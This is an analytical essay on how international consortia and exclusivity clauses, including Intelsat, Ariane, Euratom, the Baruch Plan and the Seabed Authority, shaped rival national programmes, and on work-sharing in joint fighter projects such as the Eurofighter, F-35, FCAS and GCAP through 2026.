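*ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)* (Russo, 1994) describes a long dispute over European rockets. Britain emphasised how much more they would cost than American ones, while France insisted throughout that Europe could have no credible space policy without them. In December 1971 the members of ESRO, Europe's space research organisation, compromised by agreeing to give priority to European rockets if a launch cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of a foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, the members could pay the full production cost of a European rocket and development costs as well.

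The 125 per cent rule is a rare indication of how much these governments valued independence (A in the earlier model). They would pay up to a quarter more for a European launch when American launches were available, and much more when they were not. The figure was a compromise between governments that disagreed, so France would probably have paid more and Britain less.

In March 1973, when Britain was content to use American rockets and West Germany was losing interest, France offered to pay for most of a new launcher, according to *The origins of Ariane* by the European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ELDO and ESRO. Ministers from ten countries met in Brussels on 31 July and bargained through the night. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* credits the Belgian minister Charles Hanin with persuading the other nine. They agreed on a package of the French rocket, a laboratory for the Shuttle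 called Spacelab that West Germany wanted, and a maritime communications satellite that Britain wanted. The engineers chose a simple design based on existing French technology, and Ariane first flew in December 1979.

*The genesis of Ariane 1*, by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the programme to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Airbus quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of both the French and European space agencies, as saying that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane. André Lebeau, another former head of the French agency, went further and argued that Ariane would never have been approved if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. All three accounts come from supporters of the project, who have reason to emphasise the American refusal.

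The dates don't quite fit that story, because the governments agreed on the restrictions on Symphonie in June 1974, almost eleven months after the decision to build Ariane. NASA's 1968 reply, which was fairly well received in Paris, and the argument over guarantees in 1970–72 could have influenced the decision. By July 1973 the United States had publicly promised to launch satellites for any country, with conditions.

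Countries that faced the same American policy also reached different conclusions. Britain wanted to buy American launches, and its existing agreement with Washington on military satellites may have led it to expect better treatment than France. West Germany owned half of Symphonie but turned towards the Shuttle after Europa II failed. Only France and Belgium never wavered in their support for a European rocket. If American restrictions had been enough to make a government want its own rocket, West Germany should have been almost as keen as France, but it gave its support only in return for Spacelab.

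French supporters had other reasons for wanting the rocket. President de Gaulle had built French policy around independence from the United States, and France already had a launch site in South America and its own small rocket, Diamant. Many European governments also feared that their industries would fall permanently behind. According to Venditti (2019), the large Western European countries doubted during the 1960s that they could win a significant role in space.

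But France could not afford the rocket alone and needed other European governments as future customers. The American conditions probably mattered most through their effect on these governments. In 1970 they were seriously considering paying for part of the Shuttle instead of a launcher, and they asked for a dependable supply of launches. NASA's acting administrator, George Low, thought the change in the voting rule could "effectively kill" European participation. An unconditional guarantee in 1970 would not have changed French ambitions, but it would have given the other governments a strong reason not to pay for them. Lebeau was therefore probably right that the American conditions helped to decide the matter, though the failure of Europa II, French money and the deals of July 1973 were also necessary.

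### Ariane's share of the market

The new rocket also launched satellites from outside Europe. Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, consistently sold more than half of the rockets used for commercial satellites during the 1990s, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Arianespace and the Ariane Family of Rockets*. In 1996 it won 19 of the 32 launch contracts signed worldwide, or 59 per cent, FlightGlobal reported.

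Ariane's share of the commercial launch market depends on whether one counts launches or satellites. The *1998 Year in Review* from the FAA, the American regulator, gives US companies 47 per cent of the world's commercial launches that year. Ariane shared the rest with other non-US launchers, including those of Russia and China, so it probably had less than half. But counting launches understates Ariane's business, because one rocket often carried two satellites. In 1996, ten Ariane 4 launches put up 15 satellites.

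American decisions after 1973 also contributed to this success. The government expected the Shuttle to make other rockets obsolete, so it had less interest in preventing a European one. It also moved commercial satellites to the Shuttle. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, it stopped launching commercial satellites on the Shuttle, and American companies had to rebuild their rocket business while Ariane was already selling launches.

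On the outcome scale, Ariane counts as built and competitive, though it competed with American rockets and not with Intelsat, which never built rockets. The United States had used its control of launches to protect its position in satellite communications, and ended up with a competitor in the launch market. An Ariane launched the first satellite of Eutelsat, the European regional system, in 1983, and Washington could no longer block such satellites by refusing to launch them.

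### Did Intelsat keep rivals out, or did the American lead?

By 1969 Intelsat had a satellite over each of the three major oceans and could serve every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In Forethought's study, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill cite this coverage, Intelsat's near-monopoly of more than a decade, and the small size of Intersputnik as evidence that Intelsat achieved its aims. Intelsat did achieve them, but an American lead would have produced much of the same result without a consortium.

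Their own table of dates shows how large the American lead was. The United States launched a communications satellite in 1958, the Soviet Union in 1965 and Western Europe in 1974. By their count, Western Europe had no successful satellite launcher of its own until 1979. Europe was in no position to compete in the 1960s, so the effect of the consortium and of NSAM 338 can only show up later, between the launch of Symphonie in 1974 and Eutelsat's first satellite in 1983.

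Even in those nine years, most of the delay had other causes. Symphonie could relay two television channels, while the Intelsat IV satellites already in service could relay twelve, so it would have been a small competitor at best. Europe's larger system was never due before 1978. Russo puts European industry about ten years behind American industry when planning began. He also reports that the telephone administrations' studies suggested satellites would hardly be profitable within Europe, where distances are short and cables were good. The administrations did not commit to using the system even when ESRO approved its development. Without the American restrictions, Europe might have had a modest commercial service a few years earlier.

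Intelsat had an advantage over a purely American system because, in most member countries, the organisation that would have to choose a rival satellite for its calls was also a part-owner of Intelsat. It had helped pay for Intelsat's satellites and had often paid for a ground station to use them. If it switched, it would have to pay for the new service and would earn less from its share in Intelsat. This gave members a reason to stay even after the technology was available elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much traffic this kept on Intelsat.

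We can separate these explanations by looking at the Soviet Union, which had its own rockets and satellites and did not need American permission. O'Connell admitted in 1968 that the United States could not stop the Soviets from launching a system and sharing it with anyone who wanted to join. He worried about a Soviet satellite over the Indian Ocean that could reach 90 per cent of the Soviet population as well as India, Egypt, Cambodia and Madagascar. The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik that year and set it up in 1971, but it never became a serious competitor.

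American control of launches cannot explain this. Forethought gives two better reasons: the Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology, and it had little to gain from an international network because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. Its Molniya satellites, which followed long, tilted orbits, served its far north well but needed ground stations that could track them. Also, most countries with a lot of international traffic had joined Intelsat by 1971, so a new member of Intersputnik could have reached few other countries through it. Intelsat was partly responsible for this last obstacle, which would have existed even if the United States had offered launches to everyone.

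## Treaty clauses that reserve a technology to one body

Intelsat's members promised in 1964 to create a single global satellite system, and the United States enforced that promise through its launch policy. Governments have written or proposed similar exclusivity clauses for nuclear fuel, atomic weapons and seabed mining. The table lists the clauses from mildest to strictest.

| Clause | Who is bound | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
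|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Member states | Setting up a separate international system without consulting Intelsat | Nobody, since its findings are advisory |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Member states | Authorising a competing satellite system | Each government, through its own licences |
| Euratom, from 1958 | Member states and their companies | Trading civil nuclear material except through a common agency | The European Commission and Court of Justice |
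| Seabed Authority, from 1994 | Parties to the Law of the Sea Convention and the firms they sponsor | Mining the international seabed without a contract | The Authority, the sponsoring states and a special court chamber |
| Baruch Plan, proposed in 1946 | Every state that joined | Owning uranium mines or plants that make bomb material | An international authority and the UN Security Council, without a veto |

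Intelsat's mild clauses protected it better than Euratom's much stricter ones protected Euratom, mostly because the United States backed Intelsat with its own licensing law.

### Intelsat: from a ban to a consultation

*The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) describes the interim agreements as a promise by every member not to authorise any competing system. Each government was responsible for keeping that promise by refusing licences to its own companies.

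When the members negotiated permanent rules, the United States proposed to keep the ban. European governments insisted on the right to a regional system that could replace land lines within Europe. The compromise was Article XIV of the agreement that took effect in 1973. A government planning a separate international system for public traffic had to give the details to Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, ensure that its satellites would not interfere with Intelsat's, and avoid "significant economic harm" to the global system. The Assembly then issued findings, which the government had to consider in good faith but could reject. Purely domestic systems had to meet only the requirement on interference, and military systems were exempt.

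Separate systems soon followed, and once Ariane was available, an adverse finding could no longer prevent their launch. Indonesia's Palapa, launched in 1976, began as a domestic network and then carried traffic for neighbouring countries. Eutelsat had its first satellite in 1983. Arabsat, which the Arab League's members founded in 1976, launched its first satellite on an Ariane in February 1985 and its second on the American Space Shuttle that June. Rein and Frank report that by 1989 the Assembly had never turned down a system under the economic test. Many members wanted their own satellite or expected to want one later, which probably made them reluctant to object to anyone else's.

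### How American law upheld the monopoly

Intelsat's position was much safer on routes to and from the United States. The 1962 Act that created COMSAT barred the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from licensing another international satellite system unless the government found that a unique official need or the national interest required it. The FCC also protected Intelsat from competition with undersea cables by controlling the total capacity on each route. Under its balanced loading rule, AT&T had to activate one Intelsat circuit for every new cable circuit. The FCC also let COMSAT charge enough to recover the full cost of its share in Intelsat.

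American law protected Intelsat from price competition even in a case where Intelsat had accepted the competitor. Some American domestic satellites had beams that also reached Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, and their owners wanted to sell service there. In 1981 James Buckley, a senior State Department official, advised the FCC to allow this only where Intelsat could not provide the service or where using Intelsat would be clearly uneconomical or impractical. The FCC later approved a link to Jamaica because the domestic satellite was cheaper. In 1988 a federal appeals court overturned that approval, finding that the law was meant to shield Intelsat from price competition. Intelsat's own Assembly had already approved the same link.

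By then the government had changed its mind about competition. Several companies had applied to build satellites that would compete with Intelsat across the oceans, among them Orion in March 1983 and Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat) in June 1984. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that such systems were in the national interest, provided that they sold their capacity or leased it long-term and did not connect to the public telephone network. A government task force calculated that these conditions would shield 90 per cent of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition. The FCC added that it would be concerned about economic harm only if "INTELSAT's very existence" were at reasonable risk.

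Rein, a former State Department official, and Frank doubted that this was lawful. They argued that Article XIV also imposed a general duty to act consistently with the single global system, and that this duty covered cables as well as satellites. In their view, a government that thought circumstances had changed could leave the treaty, but could not stay in and follow only the parts it liked. The Jamaica ruling suggested that an American court might agree. But no court had reviewed the policy on separate systems, and no Intelsat body could compel the United States to change it.

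An Ariane rocket launched PanAmSat's first satellite in June 1988. The FCC abolished balanced loading that year, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which could carry about 40,000 telephone calls at once, opened in December. Article XIV's consultation procedure did not apply to such cables, and Forethought recounts that Intelsat lost direct voice traffic between countries to them in the 1990s.

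Competition then forced Intelsat to lower its charges to keep customers in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination meant it had to lower them in poor countries too, where customers had few alternatives. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to subsidise a system meant to win friends in the developing world. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. Intelsat did so in July 2001 and bought PanAmSat five years later.

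The American licensing rules probably delayed private rivals by years. Western Union had a domestic satellite in orbit from 1974, so American companies had the technology long before a private satellite carried traffic across the Atlantic in 1988. Companies applied to compete in quick succession once they thought Washington might approve. The rules do not account for all fourteen years, because foreign telephone administrations, which part-owned Intelsat, would have resisted a competitor anyway. The treaty by itself had much less effect. Its full ban applied mainly when Europe could not yet build a rival, and European governments secured a weaker clause before Europe was able to build one.

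### Euratom: a common agency for nuclear fuel

Unlike Intelsat, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) had rules that bound companies directly and a court to enforce them. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it by a treaty signed in March 1957. They expected nuclear fuel to be scarce and wanted every member to have equal access to it.

The Euratom Treaty set up a Supply Agency with first option on ores and nuclear fuel produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including contracts for imports. A German power company that wanted Canadian uranium therefore could not contract directly with the mine. The treaty also made Euratom the owner of all "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that were subject to its inspections.

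This ownership was weak because whoever lawfully held the material had an unlimited right to use and consume it. The Community's property therefore appeared mainly in an account that the Agency kept. The treaty also reserved no type of reactor or enrichment plant to Euratom. Members could build any type they liked, provided they obtained the fuel through the Agency and accepted inspections.

Euratom's inspection and ownership rules did not cover material in military use. Jean Monnet, the French campaigner for European integration, had wanted the members to renounce nuclear weapons, and Prime Minister Guy Mollet at first agreed. French supporters of a bomb objected, and in July 1956 Mollet assured parliament that Euratom would leave France free to make one. Under the treaty, inspectors had no access to material once a member was processing it for defence, and Community ownership ended at the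 same point because it covered only material under inspection. France tested its bomb in 1960 without breaking the treaty. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so Euratom's supply rules do not explain its restraint.

The Agency's monopoly caused civil users little difficulty because uranium turned out to be plentiful. Rules from 1960 let them negotiate directly with uranium producers and send the finished contract to the Agency for approval. If the Agency could not supply material within a reasonable time or at a reasonable price, the treaty allowed users to buy abroad without going through the Agency.

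France went further and stopped recognising the monopoly. The treaty required the member governments, meeting in the Council, to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. They did neither, so France concluded that the rules had lapsed in 1965 and made contracts without the Agency. The Commission sued, and in December 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that the old rules remained in force until the Council adopted new ones, and that France had broken them. By then France's nuclear programme was well established, and the ruling concerned only how France bought and sold nuclear material.

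The Agency could still use its powers in the 1990s, when it limited purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet republics. A German power company sued, and the European courts upheld the Agency's decision. The clause could therefore shape a market when the Commission and the Agency wanted it to. But it failed to prevent national programmes because the members had never agreed to give them up, and several went on to build national nuclear industries.

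### The Baruch Plan: ownership and punishment

The Baruch Plan would have ruled out national bomb programmes. It grew out of a report that Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, published in March 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, shaped much of the report's reasoning. According to the report, ordinary inspection is weak when countries may run their own plutonium plants, because inspectors have to prove that someone has diverted material or intends to. If only an international body could own such plants, finding a national plant would be enough to prove a violation.

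Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium and thorium mines to the plants that made fissile material. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any government trying to cheat. National bodies could do less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors, under the Authority's licence and inspection.

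Baruch added penalties for possessing a bomb or material ready for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the nine or so it then had, but only after the control system was working.

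Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, which was its only sure protection in a United Nations where the United States usually had a majority. It also objected that foreign managers would interfere in its whole economy by owning its mines and deciding which plants it could have. In 1947 it accepted periodic inspection of declared facilities but still refused international ownership.

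The Soviet objection to the sequence had some force. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then delayed or withdrawn, they would have kept the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them, and the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. This is the hold-up problem again, with much higher stakes than an increase in fees. The Soviet programme was also well under way. Its first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and five days later the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the matter in June 1948.

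Acheson thought the argument about the veto had been unnecessary, because punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war, and a voting rule would not affect whether that war happened. His version of the plan might have offended Moscow less, but it probably would not have changed the result, since Stalin had made the bomb the state's first priority almost a year before Baruch spoke. The plan's failure therefore shows how hard it is to get a determined rival to accept international ownership while another state is ahead, but it is little evidence of how well such ownership would work once states had accepted it.

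### The Seabed Authority and a state outside the treaty

The international seabed is the only place where a clause of this kind now faces a powerful state that never accepted it. Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody can own the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the International Seabed Authority controls all mining there on behalf of humankind. The Authority has 172 member states and several other members, including the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). It is mainly a regulator, but the Convention also provides for an international mining company, the Enterprise, which does not yet operate.

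The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 and refused to sign the Convention in 1982, largely because of its mining terms. In 1984 it reached an understanding with seven allies, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, to respect one another's claims. This began a rival legal system, which the Authority's supporters ended by compromise. A 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of mining technology and gave industrial countries more influence over decisions. By 1998 all seven allies had joined the Convention, but the United States had not.

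For about thirty years even American companies preferred the Authority's rules. Lockheed Martin held American exploration licences dating from 1984, but its British subsidiary obtained a contract from the Authority in 2013, with Britain as sponsor. A contract gave a company rights that nearly every other country would recognise, which mattered to companies that hoped to borrow money for a mine. The exclusive clause therefore influenced firms from a country it did not bind. It is less clear whether the clause prevented any mining, because metal prices and technical difficulties had discouraged investors since the early 1980s.

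The Authority has been much slower to provide access to the mining it controls. It has worked on its mining code since 2000, and the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the rules for commercial mining are still unfinished, with talks continuing into 2027. 46 countries want a moratorium or precautionary pause. The Authority's experts found that many contractors were spending less on exploration than planned, and the contractors blamed the missing rules. In the model, B (the value of access through the common body) has fallen close to zero for a company that wants to mine soon.

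The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold the Authority's exploration contracts through Nauru and Tonga, turned to the United States in March 2025. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed licences, including those for international waters. The order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025), emphasises mineral supplies "independent of foreign adversary control". An American source of these metals would therefore have a value to Washington (A) that a mine under the Authority would not.

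The American process has advanced slowly. By 30 July 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, had certified one of the company's exploration applications, according to a letter published by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026). Certification is a step towards a licence, and two conservation groups sued over it in September. The company's more important application combines exploration with commercial mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) invited public comment on it in August, with a hearing in October.

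The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide on its seabed mining application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision is probably only about certification, since Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* lists an environmental review as a later step. In November 2026 the US government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases, covering 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). Those leases are in American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

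The Authority cannot discipline the United States, so it has tried to use its power over the company's subsidiaries. In January 2026 it asked 21 contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, including the duty to accept its control of the seabed. All 21 reported no breaches. The subsidiaries from Nauru and Tonga then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea. These were the first contentious proceedings brought there, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain to the two firms the basis of its inquiry, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

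Two days later, the Authority's Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract. Several members stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace objected that the parent company had used data gathered under the Authority's contracts in its American applications. Those applications also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

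The members can enforce the Authority's mandate more effectively than the Authority can, because a company with an American permit still needs ships, refineries and buyers. When The Metals Company tested its nodule collector in 2022, it used a ship belonging to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a party to the Convention. If governments such as Switzerland, Canada and Japan barred their companies from taking part, mining under an American permit would become slower and more expensive. Conservation groups have urged members to do this. In July 2026 the members unanimously reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate, but could not agree to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside that mandate.

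## Contracts and work shares: satellites and fighter aircraft

Aerospace companies often lobby hardest for a national programme, because they would build it. A consortium can reduce that pressure by giving them contracts. But if it buys from the best bidder, most of the money goes to the member that already has the strongest industry. Spreading the work more evenly usually makes the product more expensive.

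### Price or proportion

A consortium that awards contracts by competition chooses the bid with the best combination of price, quality and delivery time, wherever the company is based. Under a proportional rule, each member's companies get a share of the work roughly equal to the share of the budget their government pays. Europeans often call this *juste retour*, or fair return.

Suppose a government values every 100 euros of contracts at 30 euros, for the jobs and skills they bring. A project costs it 100 euros under competition and 120 under a proportional rule, because of duplication and weaker suppliers. If its companies would win only 17 euros of contracts under competition, the net cost is 100 − 0.3 × 17 = 95. Under the proportional rule they win 120 and the net cost is 120 − 0.3 × 120 = 84, so the government prefers the more expensive project. A member whose companies would win 177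 under competition has a net cost of 47 and would be worse off under the proportional rule.

The valuation of 30 and the extra cost of a fifth are invented, but the 17 and the 177 come from Intelsat.

### Where Intelsat spent its money

Intelsat's interim agreements required it to choose suppliers based on quality, price and timely delivery. A country's investment counted only when bids were otherwise comparable, and they seldom were. American companies such as Hughes and RCA had entered the field early and could draw on NASA's studies.

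By 1972 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of its spending. The other members supplied 48 per cent and received 8 per cent. Their companies therefore got about 17 cents for every dollar their countries put in, while American companies got $1.77.

Members also complained that COMSAT kept too much research in its own laboratories. Under their pressure, the share of research spending going to outside contractors rose from 13 per cent in 1968 to 50 per cent in 1972. This helped Europe less than it might seem, because outside contractors could also be American, and the 92 per cent figure dates from the end of this period.

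European companies couldn't win large contracts without experience, which they needed such contracts to get. Some gained a little as subcontractors to Hughes, but they learned only to make parts of an American design. The obvious solution was for European governments to pay for their own satellites, as France and West Germany did with Symphonie, partly to win more Intelsat contracts.

Intelsat's buying was only one reason for a separate European industry. Muller (1987), in *International Collaboration in Advanced Technology*, describes a widespread belief in Europe that European companies could not catch up with American ones in aerospace, computers or nuclear energy without government help. European ministries would probably have paid for some satellites even if Intelsat had bought more in Europe. But Intelsat's record made it hard to argue that membership was an adequate substitute for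 a European industry.

### Geographical return in the European Space Agency

ESA wrote the proportional rule into its 1975 convention. It divides a country's share of contracts by its share of contributions to get a "return coefficient". A country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and wins 8 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8, which was the original minimum. Members later raised the minimum above 0.9. ESA also gives more weight to technically interesting work, so it can't satisfy a member with contracts for car parks and fences. Calculated without those weights, the coefficient for Intelsat's members outside the United States was 0.17.

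ELDO's division of work went badly. Britain, France and West Germany each built and managed one stage of its rocket, nobody had enough authority over the whole project, and ELDO never put a satellite into orbit.

ESRO and ESA gave their own staff much more control and kept some competition. European companies formed standing alliances, such as MESH and COSMOS, each with members in several countries. Two alliances could then bid against each other for a satellite, and the work would be divided among several countries whichever one won.

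The geographical return rule still costs money, but nobody knows exactly how much because ESA doesn't build the same satellite under different rules to compare the costs. Production of the Ariane 6 rocket is spread over 13 countries, while its American competitor SpaceX makes most of its rocket parts itself. In a 2024 report for the EU, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi recommended that ESA gradually abandon the rule. ESA has also begun to experiment with letting companies compete first in some programmes, after which governments adjust their contributions to match what their companies have won.

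ESA's founders hoped to absorb national programmes. Their convention includes a commitment to integrate them into the European programme "progressively and as completely as possible", especially for applications satellites. This worked well for small members, since a Danish or Belgian company could supply equipment for satellites that its own government would never have bought. Britain also put most of its civil space money through ESA for decades.

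France and West Germany were harder to satisfy. Muller's study covers the joint communications satellite programme, on which nine countries spent more than $400 million over more than ten years. In the late 1970s ESA planned a large satellite called H-SAT, but its members disagreed over the project and abandoned it. France and West Germany built the television satellites TDF and TV-SAT together, while other members pursued a smaller joint project that became Olympus. The Franco-German satellites reached orbit in the late 1980s but attracted few viewers, so they count as built but marginal.

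Muller concludes that a large, technically advanced European country does best in a joint project if it wants security of supply, but in a national one if it wants economic growth. For large countries that are less advanced, he recommends doing both at once to secure supply. One satellite programme is limited evidence for such general advice, but the distinction helps explain why geographical return did not keep France and West Germany in H-SAT. Geographical return guaranteed their companies a share of the work, but a company that wants to sell satellites abroad must be able to deliver a complete one.

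### Why France left the European fighter

The same problem is worse with fighter aircraft, because a joint project can have only one lead designer. In 1983 the air forces of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed on the outline of a common fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could land on its carriers and sell well abroad, while Britain and West Germany wanted a heavier one, mainly for air defence. France also wanted its manufacturer, Dassault, to lead the design and do a large share of the work. France left in August 1985, and the other four countries built the Eurofighter.

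They divided production according to how many aircraft each planned to buy:

| Country | Planned order in 1998 | Share of production (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37.4 |
| Germany | 180 | 29.0 |
| Italy | 121 | 19.5 |
| Spain | 87 | 14.0 |

This gave governments a reason to keep their orders up. Germany had meant to cut its order to 140 aircraft, but added 40 as part of a deal that protected its share of the work. Dividing the work also led to odd arrangements, with Italy making the left wings, Britain and Spain making the right wings, and each of the four countries having its own assembly line.

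Dassault had started building a demonstrator for its own fighter, the Rafale, before France left. The demonstrator flew in July 1986, only eleven months after the break. The quarrel ended any chance of absorbing the French design into the joint one, but it did not create that design. In the terms of the earlier model, p was high and France had already spent some of C.

A larger share of the work probably would not have kept France in without the design lead as well, and British Aerospace had a strong claim to that lead. It was building its own demonstrator, which flew a month after Dassault's. If the partners had given Dassault the lead, they might have lost Britain instead.

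The Rafale entered service in the early 2000s and had no foreign buyer until Egypt ordered it in 2015. By 2025 foreign governments had ordered almost 300, more than France had, and the Rafale had beaten the Eurofighter in several competitions. It clearly counts as built and competitive, though it took about thirty years to become competitive.

### The F-35 and Turkey

The United States organised the F-35 fighter differently. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build it in October 2001, so who would lead was settled before most partners joined. Eight countries contributed more than $4 billion to development. Britain paid about half of that, and Turkey paid $175 million. None of them got a guaranteed share of the work. Their companies could bid for contracts, and Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers chose the bids that offered the best value.

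A small share of the work on the F-35 can be worth more than a large share of the work on a European fighter, because the partners planned to buy some 3,000 aircraft. Even so, several governments complained early on that their companies were winning too little work. Lockheed Martin then set aside some contracts for companies in partner countries, without opening them to full competition.

Even the possibility of winning contracts can keep a country in a consortium, as it did Canada. Justin Trudeau won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the F-35, but his government kept paying its annual contribution so that Canadian companies could go on bidding. In January 2023 it announced an order for 88 F-35s.

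No other partner developed a rival to the F-35 in the same generation, but the project was only part of the reason. Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had no company that could have designed one, and Britain and Italy were still paying for the Eurofighter.

Turkey was the exception. It had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it received a Russian air defence system, the S-400. American officials feared that the system's radars would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme within days of the delivery. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish industry would lose $9 billion of future work. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards aircraft that it never received, an extreme case of the hold-up problem.

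Turkey decided to build its own fighter, the KAAN, in 2010, before it was expelled from the F-35 programme, and planned to fly the two aircraft alongside each other. Membership in the programme did not prevent this rival project and may have helped it, since Turkish Aerospace Industries, which builds the KAAN, had learned to make fuselage sections for the F-35. Expulsion made the national project much more important because Turkey no longer had an alternative.

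Turkey's KAAN fighter first flew in February 2024, and Indonesia agreed in 2025 to buy 48. The early aircraft use American engines, which need an American export licence. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up the licences. Turkey is developing its own engine, but until it is ready the United States can delay the aircraft.

### Europe's joint fighters in late 2026

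France and Germany repeated much of the 1985 argument in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which they started in 2017 and Spain later joined. Dassault was supposed to lead on the fighter itself, but it had only about a third of the work, because the three countries shared the work about equally and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain.

On 8 June 2026 the German government announced that Chancellor Merz and President Macron had given up on the joint aircraft because the companies could not agree. According to AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*, Berlin wants to continue the part of the project that links aircraft, drones and other equipment in a network.

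A possible successor appeared within days. AFP's *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday* describes Team Gen 6, an alliance of eight mostly German companies led by Airbus. The companies had already sent the defence minister a position paper and wanted contracts by the second half of the year. They had kept the idea of a German-led aircraft despite the work on FCAS.

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a project of Britain, Italy and Japan, is doing better. It began in December 2022, when the three countries merged a British-led design with Japan's plans for a national fighter, so the Japanese programme counts as absorbed. Each country's industry owns a third of Edgewing, the company that designs the aircraft.

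GCAP, however, has had funding problems. Britain was months late with its defence investment plan, and the partners had to keep work going with a £686 million stopgap contract. Japan, which wants the aircraft by 2035, was openly annoyed. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, reports that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. Britain then promised £8.6 billion over four years, and on 3 July the partners gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion.

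Germany has to decide whether to join GCAP. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered it a part in the programme in October, and dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026) reports that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, planned talks with Italy and Japan about the terms. Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to Knauth (2026), in *Boris Pistorius News*. The alternative is an aircraft that Airbus would develop with other European partners for the early 2040s. Pistorius does not think German industry could develop such an aircraft alone, but he worries that German membership might delay GCAP.

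Airbus executives disagree about joining GCAP, the UK-Japan-Italy fighter programme. Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, as saying that the company could join. Michael Schöllhorn, who heads its defence business, is much less keen. In an interview summarised in *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber* (2026), he said that Airbus wanted to develop real technology, not just make "the fin or a wing", and that GCAP, at 60 tonnes, would be more of a bomber than the fighter Germany needs.

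Workers at Airbus's military aircraft plant in Manching oppose GCAP. On 23 November their works council called on the chancellor's office to approve a German fighter immediately, according to hartpunkt's *Airbus-Betriebsrat fordert sofortigen Entwicklungsstart für neuen Kampfjet* (2026). The council would let foreign partners join later (Satam, *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*, 2026). According to Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026), a member of parliament from Merz's party prefers a project with Spain and Sweden, which a defence ministry paper reportedly also recommends. Italy supports full German membership of GCAP and sees observer status as a way to speed it up.

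These objections make sense given how GCAP has divided the work. If Germany became an equal partner, each founder's share would fall from 33 per cent to 25 per cent, and the founders would have to hand over work their companies have already started. If they refused, Germany would pay for an aircraft that others had designed. A late member can bring money when the project needs it, but by then the earlier members have taken the most desirable work.

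### Committed buyers

A consortium can also discourage a rival by signing up the largest customers before the rival has a product. Fighters cost a great deal to develop, and each aircraft has to carry part of that cost. If development costs D, production costs c per aircraft and a manufacturer sells N of them, it needs an average price of

c + D/N

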